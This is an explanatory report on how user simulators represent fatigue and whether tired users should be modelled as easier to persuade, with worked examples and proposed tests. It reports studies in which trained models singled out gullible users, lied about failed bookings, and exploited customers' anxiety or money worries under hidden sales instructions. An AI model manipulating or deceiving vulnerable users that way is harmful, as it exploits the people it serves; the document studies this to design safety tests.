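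None of these figures includes when users planned to stop. Interviews suggest one reason some users might stay longer than they planned. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described replies that kept ending in another question. When one man told his companion that he felt better, which could have ended the conversation, it asked him to describe the feeling. As another user left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear about his day that night, after he had finished studying.

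Questions at the end of a chatbot's replies give the user something to answer when they might otherwise have left. But interviews can't show how much longer the conversations became, or whether the questions have more effect late at night. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a review for Virginia's legislature, found little evidence that design features such as prolonged conversation and weak ways to disengage cause emotional harm. Sixteen US states had nonetheless passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026.

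### Reminders to take a break

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The company said it judged success by return visits rather than session length. By that standard, a reminder that ends tonight's conversation does no harm if the user comes back tomorrow. That is a reason to think OpenAI could accept effective reminders, but it isn't evidence that these reminders work.

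Results from social media are mixed. University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research in which TikTok's efforts to curb use seemed to make users who were less sceptical of advertising more engaged. More sceptical users largely ignored the break reminders and did not significantly change their behaviour.

The Danish planning group cut its use, but the reminders may not have been the reason. These teenagers opened social media 38% less often, while their average session became 27% longer, so they seem to have saved time mainly by starting fewer sessions. The average can rise even if no session gets longer, because people may skip the shortest visits first. Someone who has sessions of 2, 2 and 8 minutes and drops a 2-minute one raises her average from 4 minutes to 5. The waiting group got no reminders about overrunning and cut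 its use slightly more, which also suggests that the interruption at the start caused much of the reduction.

Planning helped teenagers with low self-control most. They cut their use by 36%, compared with 25% for those with high self-control. Stating a number of minutes may matter because the later reminder can then refer to a specific plan, unlike a general suggestion to take a break. Garcia Pires and Serdarevic tested general encouragement in a survey experiment with 1,072 Norwegians, who read about the benefits of less screen time, wrote down such benefits themselves, wrote about relaxation techniques, or did none of these. The exercises had no significant effect on people's stated motivation to change their habits. However, the researchers did not track phone use, and a single survey exercise is a weaker prompt than a message that arrives in the middle of a session.

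A six-second wait might have stopped the woman on the sofa from opening the app, but once she was scrolling, only an interruption could help. A company could test whether reminders work less well at 1 a.m. by asking users in the afternoon when they want to stop that night, then randomly sending or withholding a reminder. Comparing their responses at 1 a.m. with the same users' responses earlier in the evening would show whether the hour made a difference.

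## How user simulators represent fatigue

Developers can also study tired users by simulating people whose state changes as they use a product. Most of this work concerns recommender systems, which choose the films, products or videos a user sees next. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommenders that use language models as agents. Simulated users were the subject of 13.3% of the papers it reviewed from 2024 (about 4 papers) and 24.7% of those from 2025 (about 23). The survey lists the calibration of simulated users as an unresolved problem.

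Several recent simulators already contain something called fatigue. It rarely means what sleep researchers or psychologists mean by the word.

### A budget that runs out

In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built A/B Agent to compare recommenders. Companies normally do this with A/B tests, showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of real users. A/B Agent is a language model that browses an imitation film site. It has a profile based on a real person's film ratings, and it can turn pages, open a film's page, watch and rate the film, or leave.

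Agents like this tend to explore far more than people do, so the researchers added fatigue. Each session starts with a budget, each action uses some of it, and the agent leaves when nothing remains. The cost of an action depends on how interesting the agent finds the page:

cost = base cost × [highest modifier − (interest − lowest interest) × (highest modifier − lowest modifier) ÷ (highest interest − lowest interest)]

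The part in brackets falls linearly as pages become more interesting, from the highest modifier on the dullest page to the lowest on the most interesting one. Suppose the budget is 30, turning a page uses 2 units before modification, and the modifiers run from 0.5 to 1.5. On the dullest pages, each turn uses 3 units, so the user leaves after ten pages. On the most interesting pages, each turn uses 1 unit, so the user leaves after thirty. (The published examples count fatigue up to 30 instead of down to zero, which is equivalent.) This resembles the exhausted-resource theory of self-control, except that interest makes the supply last longer.

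The base costs probably correct for the habits of each language model, and don't appear to describe human tiredness. Opening a film's page has a base cost of 2 when GPT-4o-mini plays the user and 15 when GPT-4o does. Watching and rating a film has a base cost of 10 with one model and 40 with the other. How much an action tires a person can't depend on which model is simulating them.

A/B Agent's ranking of five recommenders nearly matched the ranking based on records of real users' choices. This mainly tests whether the agent has realistic tastes, and Zhang, Li and colleagues never compared the agent with a version that doesn't tire. They credit the fatigue system with the difference in average clicks between agents labelled as having low (3.2), medium (4.0) and high (5.8) activity, but the labels alone could have produced that difference.

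Each session also starts fresh, regardless of the time of day or how little the user has slept. If A/B Agent simulated the woman on the sofa, she would be as rested when she opened the site at 1 a.m. as at 1 p.m.

### Three hidden states

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, use a more elaborate design. Their simulator describes a user by three numbers between 0 and 1, called cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (how well the items fit the user's self-image). After each item, the simulator updates the reserve:

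new reserve = old reserve + 0.35 × (attraction − fatigue)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the simulator uses 0 or 1 instead. Attraction is the average of the item's novelty and its mismatch with the user's usual preferences, on the theory that surprising things arouse interest. Fatigue is the average of the item's complexity and its similarity to what the user has just consumed.

For example, a user with a reserve of 0.6 might see a long, complicated item similar to the last few. If the item's novelty is 0.3 and its mismatch is 0.5, its attraction is 0.4. If its complexity is 0.6 and its similarity is 0.8, its fatigue is 0.7. The new reserve is 0.6 + 0.35 × (0.4 − 0.7) = 0.495, and five more such items would bring it to zero. If the next item instead had an attraction of 0.7 and a fatigue of 0.4, the reserve would return to 0.6.

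The simulator's fatigue is closer to boredom or overload than to sleepiness, and fresh content relieves it. A simulated user who spent an hour on short, simple and varied videos could finish with more reserve than they started with. The other two states instead each move 35% of the way towards a target that depends on the latest item.

Real click logs record what people chose, but not how they felt. Zhang, Shen and colleagues therefore fit the simulator to the logs in three steps:

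1. They replay a real person's clicks through the equations, which produces a reference sequence of states.
2. They match this sequence with one from the simulator, allowing for differences in length and pace.
3. They train a small model to choose what the real person chose at the best-matching points.

The logs shape the simulated user's choices but don't change the equations. The rate of 0.35 didn't come from human data either. The researchers tried five rates between 0.10 and 0.70 and kept the one that gave the smallest gap between the simulator's states and reference states produced by the same equations. They acknowledge that this gap measures internal consistency, and that nobody has validated the states against independent measurements of people. They add that the fitting may reinforce any error in the equations.

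The states seem to contain some useful information. In one test, the simulator matched 28.0% of real choices with them and 24.5% without. But changing the weight of complexity in the fatigue score from a half to a quarter or three quarters moved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Clicks alone therefore provide little evidence for one definition of fatigue over another, and even less that the users were tired.

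It is also unclear how low reserve changes a user's behavior. The small model makes most of the decisions, and it can only click on an item or move on. When its confidence is too low, a language model takes over, choosing between the same two actions. The language model's instructions forbid turning the page twice in a row, require a click when there is no next page, and describe the user's psychological state as a signal to consider, not a constraint. Neither model can end the session, so a user whose reserve has reached zero keeps browsing. The small model may have learned to skip more items when reserve is low, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues don't report whether it did.

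### A label that lowers standards

Many simulators put a user's characteristics into the language model's instructions as labels. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a label for activity in two existing simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. This label should affect how long a user browses but not what the user likes. For each simulated user, they built a list of 20 items, spread over five pages that got steadily worse. They then changed the label from low to high for users with low activity and kept those users' tastes the same.

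These are the results for Agent4Rec with films:

| Share of well-matched films | Activity label | Average pages browsed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| 1 in 2 | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| 1 in 10 | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 1 in 10 | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

The activity label affected scores far more than the quality of the films did. Simulated users labelled very active gave a poor list about twice the score that those labelled inactive gave a much better one, so a developer who relied on these scores could pick the worse recommender. The active users also chose more films that didn't suit them. Labels for conformity and for varied tastes had much smaller effects.

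Kim and colleagues argue that real people don't behave like this, because more active users gave lower ratings on average in both of their datasets. The correlation was −0.37 for films but only −0.07 for CDs. Both figures also come from comparing different people, so, as with Lundh's typists, they can't show what happens to one person's standards during a long session.

They fix this by judging each page before the activity label can influence the decision to stay. From a person's history, they calculate how many of that person's five favourite categories an item belongs to on average. If that average is 2 and the films on a new page average 1.2, the page scores 0.6. For films, any page below 0.7 gets the label "below", and two such pages in a row force the user to leave, however active they are. A page that meets the person's usual standard keeps them for at least one more page. In less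 clear cases, fatigue built up during the session still counts towards leaving.

With the change, simulated users browsed fewer poor pages and showed less of the inflated satisfaction that came with browsing them. For Agent4Rec with films, the change also raised the score for how human the behaviour looked from 3.57 to 4.15 out of 5, but another language model gave that score.

A rule that makes simulated users leave after two bad pages may remove the behaviour that research on compulsive use is meant to study. Someone who scrolls for forty minutes past her intended bedtime may well sit through many pages she doesn't much like. The rule would give her simulated counterpart dependable self-control that she may not have.

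Adding "tired" to a simulated user's description could likewise change the user's other characteristics. The developer may intend the word only to shorten sessions, but the language model may also make the user irritable, careless or easily pleased. Changing only that word and measuring everything the user does, as Kim and colleagues did for activity, would show such side effects.

### Leaving and yielding

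Fatigue can make a user leave or give in. The difference matters a great deal when a developer trains an AI system on simulated users. For example, a system might receive a point each time a user accepts an offer. A user who isn't tired accepts 10% of offers, and a session without fatigue lasts for 20 offers. In a session with fatigue, the user becomes tired after the tenth offer.

| Effect of fatigue | Offers seen | Expected acceptances |
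|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 |
| The user leaves at once | 10 | 1 |
| The user stays and accepts 30% | 20 | 4 |
| The user accepts 30% but leaves after five more offers | 15 | 2.5 |

Wearing users out hurts the system if they leave when tired, but helps it if they give in, because it can keep them until they are tired and hold its offers until then. Both may happen in real people, in which case the result depends on which effect is stronger. In this example, the system still does better with users who tire than with users who never do.

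A/B Agent models only the kind of fatigue that makes users leave. This limits how long a system can keep them, but it doesn't remove every bad incentive. In the worked example, the most interesting pages kept the user for three times as many actions as the least interesting ones. A system trained on such users would learn to make its pages absorbing, which could serve people well or could keep them awake late at night.

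In the simulators that Kim and colleagues modified, fatigue likewise only makes users more likely to leave. Highly active users do accept worse items, which is a form of yielding, but this is an unintended effect of a lasting trait and is unrelated to tiredness.

PsyBer-Agent has no rule of either kind, but its developers tested whether users follow the crowd by changing ratings, popularity badges and the tone of other people's comments. In seven of the eight settings, the simulated users' own comments almost always matched the tone of the displayed comments. Their clicks hardly changed, except in one setting, where clicks moved noticeably away from the items with positive cues. The developers didn't separate users with high and low reserve, so the test can't show whether depleted users were easier to sway.

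None of these designs deliberately makes a tired user easier to persuade. Some simulated users in Williams and Carroll's study of manipulation gave in, but their vulnerability was a fixed trait rather than a temporary state.

### Language models acting tired

A developer could try to fill this gap by telling a language model to play someone who has been awake for eighteen hours. Sleep loss does not affect the model, so it has to infer from its training how such a person would behave. It may have learned this partly from records of real tired people and partly from textbook accounts of ego depletion.

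Nobody appears to have tested whether models given such instructions behave like tired people or like the textbook account of tiredness. The closest experiment is on cognitive load. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people talked with a chatbot and then made a decision. Some first answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared a series of options, each described by reference to earlier ones (such as a performer who plays as many shows as the second and earns half as much as the first), and had to remember the details of the last. The second group reported much higher mental demand (d of about 0.9 to 1.1).

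The decisions tested for framing effects, in which a change of wording changes people's choices, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. The harder conversation strengthened two of three framing effects but did not affect status quo bias. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models the same conversations, along with each participant's age, sex and similar details, and asked them to answer as that person. One version of the instructions described the model as a participant in a study, and another told it to be highly susceptible to bias.

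The table gives the size of the bias for three of the six decisions as Cohen's h, which is like Cohen's d but for differences between percentages.

| Decision | Earlier conversation | People | GPT-4.1, plain instructions | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (framing) | Simple | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Risky choice (framing) | Complex | 0.73 | 2.45 | 0.81 |
| Car or public transport (framing) | Simple | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
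| Car or public transport (framing) | Complex | 0.57 | 1.98 | 0.74 |
| Investment (status quo) | Simple | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Investment (status quo) | Complex | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.76 |

With plain instructions, GPT-4.1 showed much larger framing effects than people did, and in the transport decision cognitive load changed the effect in the wrong direction. Telling the model to be biased brought its framing effects much closer to people's, but it also created a very large bias in the investment decision, where people had almost none. The model seems to have applied the instruction even where people would resist the bias.

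Across all six decisions, the effects of load on this version of GPT-4.1 correlated with its effects on people at 0.77. For the newer GPT-5 with plain instructions, the correlation was −0.77. With only six decisions, neither correlation is statistically significant. Pilli and Nallur state in their abstract that the models reproduced the human effects of load, which is more than these results support.

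The models' predictions also depended little on how each person was coping. When the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text, GPT-4.1 predicted their choices about as well as before. Its predictions were based on the kind of conversation, so it might make the same predictions for everyone awake at 1 a.m., including people who are at their best then.

Simulated people can also be too accurate. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reproduced several classic findings, including Milgram's obedience experiment, but some of the models it tested gave more accurate answers than people do in a wisdom-of-crowds test. A model that has difficulty simulating ignorance may also have difficulty simulating fatigue, and could keep noticing flaws in a weak argument that an exhausted person would miss.

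Models do better at estimating how demanding a task is. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to write emails, shop on a website or talk with an AI agent, then rate the workload on a standard questionnaire. Language models came closest to these ratings when they played a human character and carried out the task themselves, though they still differed from people in which sources of workload they identified. Estimates like these could replace the arbitrary values in a fatigue budget, but they wouldn't show what a person does once tired.

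Researchers could test whether a model is imitating tired people or textbook descriptions of fatigue by using cases in which the two differ. A model that follows the early literature should lose self-control after five minutes of crossing out letters, whereas real people lose little or none. It might also accept any argument when told that it is tired, which real people don't do even at their worst time of day.

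Published experiments make poor tests, however, because their results may already be in a model's training data. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models can draw on memorised data and sometimes recognise a test, infer its purpose and change their behaviour. Experiments still under way would be more informative. For instance, developers could record a model's predictions for the University of Arizona's planned 2 a.m. tests before anyone knows how the volunteers behaved.

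## Should simulators make self-control depend on the user's state?

A developer who wants simulated users to give in more easily when tired would have to add that weakness on purpose. The case for adding it rests on five claims:

1. Some temporary states lower people's resistance to influence.
2. They do so in everyday use of apps and chatbots as well as in the laboratory.
3. An AI system can detect the state from cues such as the hour, the length of the session or the user's typing.
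4. Training would reward the system for acting on those cues.
5. A simulator whose users never tire would hide the problem.

### From the laboratory to the phone

Some states lower resistance to some kinds of influence. A night without sleep made students more likely to sign a false statement, and distraction can make weak arguments more persuasive. But strong arguments persuaded people less at their worst time of day, and judges refused more requests as a session wore on.

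A simulator that lowered every user's resistance at night would get these last two cases wrong. The evidence better fits a narrower rule, that tired users tend to choose whichever option takes the least effort.

It is harder to show that these effects carry over to everyday use. Tadepalli (2026) argues in the essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI systems persuade people very effectively in studies, but that there is no evidence of this happening in the real world. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), supports part of that view. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument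 moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of chatbot persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. If so, tiredness also has less persuasion to amplify in everyday use. If tiredness doubled the effect of any persuasion, it would add 0.36 standard deviations to the effect of the open conversation, but only 0.034 to the effect of the eight weeks of quiet argument.

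However, an app can display an offer without waiting for the user to raise the subject, and tapping a button is easier than changing one's mind about economic policy. A momentary weakness also matters more when its result is hard to undo. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among participants who were surveyed again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points. An opinion formed at 1 a.m. may fade too, but a subscription bought at that hour renews automatically. The laboratory findings are therefore most likely to apply to quick decisions with lasting consequences, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

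### Detecting a tired user

An app can record the time of day, the length of the current session and how fast someone types, but none of these is a good measure of tiredness. At 1 a.m., one user may have been awake for eighteen hours and another may have just got up for a night shift. Someone may type slowly because they are exhausted or because they are holding a rail on a bus.

Sensors could give a system more information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that adapted to people's physiological state without telling them. The researchers caution that their comparison of the conversations' form does not test how accurately the system recognised emotions or explain how sensing affected persuasion. The study is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can tell when someone is tired.

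A system can also do better late at night without detecting tiredness, if its most eager users happen to be the ones awake. So a developer who finds that a system targets those hours can't conclude that it is exploiting tired people. Users may also tell a chatbot that they are exhausted, in which case it doesn't have to infer their tiredness.

### What training rewards

A 2024 study by Williams and Carroll is still the clearest evidence that training can teach a model to pick out vulnerable users. They rewarded models for simulated users' approval. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. "Gameable" users, sometimes only 2% of the total, approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Each user had a short background description, and the gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the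 chatbot. The model learned to single out these users even when their descriptions did not present them as gullible.

Gameability was a lasting trait in that study, and conversations were only one or two turns long, so the model never had to wait for a user to become vulnerable. Keeping users talking until they tire would take planning over many turns. Williams and Carroll tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harmful behaviour than the short conversations had. But a model with access to the time can treat the same user differently at 1 a.m. without such planning.

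A system that can show an offer at every opportunity gains nothing by choosing when to show it. Timing helps only when prompts are limited. If the system may send one prompt a day, or loses reward for sending too many, it has a reason to save each prompt for the hour when it works best.

Later work suggests that models can exploit vulnerable people without training on simulated users. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models play a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the secret instruction, the assistant always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's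 lack of money as a reason to take it.

The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, which described the customer as, for example, either too anxious to think straight or calm and in no hurry. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open-source models, the hidden instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. This gap grew to 11.6 percentage points when the instruction also offered the model points for success and told it to consider the customer's beliefs, wishes and fears.

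Jiang and colleagues did not test tiredness, and their results show that exploitation isn't inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it more often, but the hidden instruction made it exploit customers who were short of money less than other customers. Still, many models with a sales target would probably use a customer's exhaustion if the customer mentioned it.

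### What a simulator without tiredness would miss

A developer who leaves tiredness out of a simulator is assuming that tiredness has no effect on self-control. This is harmless while the system trains only on simulated users, because they don't become easier to influence late at night and the system can't learn to exploit it. The risk arises if the company later continues training on real users whose resistance does vary.

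General safety tests could then miss the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, Williams and Carroll's therapy model scored about the same on standard tests of flattery and toxic language as it had before training, because those tests didn't include the kind of user who set off the harmful behaviour. Tests without late-night users would have the same gap. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) audited a large commercial recommender that used timing, but gave every simulated user the same standard timing values. That was reasonable for studying whether the recommender favoured popular items, but it could not have revealed different treatment at night.

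But developers can look for such treatment without weakening simulated users' self-control. They could adapt Jiang and colleagues' paired messages so that one customer says it is past midnight and they have been up since six, while the other says it is mid-morning and they slept well. An assistant that pushes the first customer harder is targeting tired people, whether or not tired people really give in more, so the test doesn't require an estimate of human self-control.

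Paired messages show only how a system already behaves. To find out what it would learn from rewards, developers need simulated users whose responses change with their state. The case for making self-control depend on the user's state is therefore strongest for systems that will keep learning from their users, and much weaker for a finished assistant that will not.

### The risk of inventing a weakness

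A system in training can learn to exploit any weakness that a developer writes into its simulated users, including one that real people don't have. Williams and Carroll's model learned to encourage gameable users because the researchers had written users who rewarded encouragement. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small share of real users would respond this way, which is easy to believe. A similar defence of simulated tiredness would work only if some real people refuse an offer when rested but accept the same offer because they are tired. Some people like this probably exist, but nobody knows how many or how much their resistance drops.

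Exaggerating a weakness in simulated users can produce false alarms. Suppose a company tests a shopping assistant on simulated users who become far more compliant after 11 p.m. The assistant learns to wait until then to make offers, so the company concludes that the assistant manipulates tired people and blocks all offers after 11. If real customers are no more compliant at that hour, the block protects nobody and annoys people who shop after a late shift. It also does nothing for customers who are distressed earlier in the day.

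A safeguard designed for one weakness may work less well against another. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation. When they left one of the four situations out of training and then tested the programs on it, the programs ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary sales pitch 73% of the time. Programs trained on the same number of replies from all four situations did so 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

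Intuition is also a poor guide to which weaknesses a system will exploit. The hidden instruction made the nine open-source models exploit customers who claimed some expertise slightly more than customers who knew little about what they were buying, although a designer might expect the opposite. Language models that play tired users could also add errors of their own, as GPT-4.1 did when researchers told it to be biased.

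The most serious risk is that an assistant trained on simulated users with an invented weakness could learn to wait until people are tired, and may keep doing so with real users even if it gains nothing. Such habits can be hard to remove. Williams and Carroll added general safety examples throughout training, but these did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But where the model had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering stopped the lies and the model began talking users out of booking at all.

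Developers could try to avoid this by penalising the assistant whenever a tired user accepts an offer. But that could teach it to treat everyone who is up late as unable to make decisions, and to withhold things they want. A man who asks at 2 a.m. for help changing his flight, for example, may need the answer before morning.

These are good reasons to keep invented weaknesses out of ordinary training, but weaker reasons to keep them out of tests. A false alarm in a test does harm mainly if the developer treats a possible failure as a prediction about real people.

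### How much the chosen number matters

Suppose an app can show a user one prompt a day. The user is tired a quarter of the time and accepts 30% of prompts when rested. A developer who wants to simulate this user needs to turn an effect size d into an acceptance rate. A common approximation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the user says yes:

log-odds when tired = log-odds when rested + 1.81 × d

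An acceptance rate of 30% means odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43, and the logarithm of that is −0.85. A d of 0.31 adds 0.56, giving −0.29, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 43%. If the app sent prompts at random times, this user would accept 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 43%, or about 33%, of them. If it sent prompts only when they were tired, they would accept 43%, which is 29% more acceptances from the same number of prompts (calculated before rounding).

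The table repeats this calculation for other values of d. Its last column assumes that the app relies on an imperfect cue, which marks 80% of tired moments as tired but also 20% of rested ones. Because rested moments are three times as common, the user is tired in only 57% of the marked moments.

| d | Acceptance when tired | Acceptance at random times | Best time to prompt | Gain if the app knows the state | Gain with the imperfect cue |
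|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 20% | 27% | When rested | 9% | 7% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | Any time | None | None |
| 0.06 | 32% | 31% | When tired | 6% | 2% |
| 0.31 | 43% | 33% | When tired | 29% | 12% |
| 0.62 | 57% | 37% | When tired | 55% | 23% |

The three positive values are ego-depletion estimates from the 36-laboratory study, the 2025 study (low end) and the 2010 meta-analysis. They describe performance on laboratory tasks, not how often people accept prompts. The negative value represents a user who resists more when tired, perhaps because they want to go to bed.

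An assistant's gain from waiting until users are tired therefore ranges from 6% to 55%, depending on which study the developer picks. A developer who reported the 55% gain as a finding would mostly be repeating the 2010 meta-analysis.

The choice can also decide whether a system passes a test. Suppose that waiting for users to tire loses the app a tenth of its acceptances, because some people close the app first. Waiting then increases acceptances only if d is above about 0.12. A system that maximises acceptances would therefore ignore tiredness and pass if d were 0.06, but would learn to wait, and so fail, if d were 0.31.

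### Five ways to handle the state

A simulator can help developers find a possible failure or estimate how large it would be with real users. Few designs do both well.

| Design | Finding a possible failure | Estimating its size |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the state out | Can't reveal what a system would learn from tired users | Assumes it is zero |
| Use one fixed value | Works if the value is large enough | Only as good as the value |
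| Fit effects of hour and session length to logs | Works if the pattern appears in past use | Possible, but other differences between hours can mislead |
| Use a range that includes zero and reversed effects | Shows which values lead to a failure | Gives limits rather than one answer |
| Use deliberately extreme users | Works best | Not suitable |

A single fixed value is the easiest to misuse, because the result looks like a measurement. Logs record what real people did, but Balog and Zhai point out that studies based on them give researchers little control over users, which makes the results harder to interpret. People who are awake at 1 a.m. differ from those who are not. The company's older system may also have sent late prompts mainly to people who were likely to accept. If so, the logs will make people look easier to persuade late at night, and a simulator fitted to them will wrongly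 build that pattern into its simulated users.

Testing a range of values makes the developer's uncertainty visible. In the example above, it would show that the system starts to wait until users are tired once d passes about 0.12. A company could then ask whether the real effect is likely to be that large, which is easier than working out its exact size. The range should include reversed effects, because tired people sometimes refuse more, and a system that learned to avoid tired users might deserve scrutiny too. Yao and colleagues similarly varied their simulated users' tastes, from strongly preferring popular items to strongly avoiding them.

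Yao and colleagues also defend deliberately unrealistic simulated users. They argue that building realistic ones is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that an audit should look for harms that are unlikely but possible. Their example is a food recommender that could encourage the few people prone to skipping meals for dessert.

Simple simulated users also let researchers separate a system's influence from the user's own tastes. In the audit of the commercial recommender, some simulated users started from a random item and then chose at random from the recommendations. The starting items averaged around the 50th percentile for popularity, and the first items chosen from the recommendations averaged about the 83rd. Because these users had no tastes, the increase must have come from the recommender.

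To study tiredness, a developer might simulate extreme users who refuse every prompt when rested and accept every prompt when tired. If a system trained on these users can see the relevant cues and still doesn't learn to favour prompting them when they are tired, it is unlikely to learn this from milder users. If it does learn this, the developer knows that the system can, but not how often it would matter to real people.

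Yao and colleagues did not retrain the recommender while their test users browsed, although its recommendations still responded to each user's choices. Developers could likewise test a finished assistant on extreme users without training it during the test, so that it doesn't learn to exploit them. To learn what further training would do, they could train a separate copy and delete it afterwards.

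At present, the safest course is to leave tiredness out of ordinary training and to test with paired messages, extreme users and a range of values. These simulations can show how often a system tries to exploit tired users, but they can't estimate the harm to real people, because measuring how often the attempts would succeed requires experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its success, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang and colleagues, that study had 10,101 participants and found that propensity did not reliably predict success.

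### Measuring the effect in people

The large AI persuasion experiments of 2026 are poorly suited to testing whether the time of day affects how easily people are persuaded. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected data only during four-hour windows each day, so that human persuaders and participants would be online together. Even with exact timestamps, researchers could compare only the hours within those windows. Many participants returned for several sessions, but they chose when to return, so their later sessions may have differed from earlier ones in more than the time of day.

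The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to what researchers need, because it followed people's use of a chatbot for eight weeks. If its logs include the time of each message, researchers could compare the same person late at night and in the afternoon. But the chatbot argued only when the policy came up naturally, so the timing of its arguments was not random. The total effect was also only 0.034 standard deviations, so a difference between day and night would be hard to detect.

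A better experiment would show the same people the same message at random times. For instance, a video app could show volunteers a message at the end of randomly chosen episodes, asking whether they want another. The message would appear only when someone was already watching, so it would not wake anyone. Some people would keep watching without the message, so comparing episodes with and without it would show how much it changed behaviour.

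Randomizing the prompts wouldn't randomize how tired the volunteers were, so the researchers would also assign each volunteer weeks of short nights and weeks of full nights in random order, as Kakoschke and colleagues did. Wrist sensors would record how much the volunteers actually slept. Comparing responses at the same hour after short and full nights would show the effect of sleep loss. Comparing responses at different hours after similar nights would show how they change during the day, although the differences would still include the effects of time awake and of whatever had kept people up.

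Someone may accept a second episode at night because they have more time, so acceptance alone doesn't show weak self-control. Each afternoon, volunteers would tell the app when they meant to stop watching that night, and the next day they would report whether they were glad they had continued. If tired volunteers accept more often but don't regret it or overrun their plans more often, the prompt probably isn't exploiting a loss of self-control.

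The number of prompts needed to detect a difference between states depends on the size of the effect. If acceptance rises from 30% to 43%, as it would with a d of 0.31, about 215 prompts in each state would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a d of 0.06, it would take about 6,200 in each state. If volunteers are tired for a quarter of the prompts, 600 people who each see 30 prompts would be roughly enough to detect this smaller effect. These figures treat each response as independent, and adjusting for what people do without a prompt would require a larger sample.
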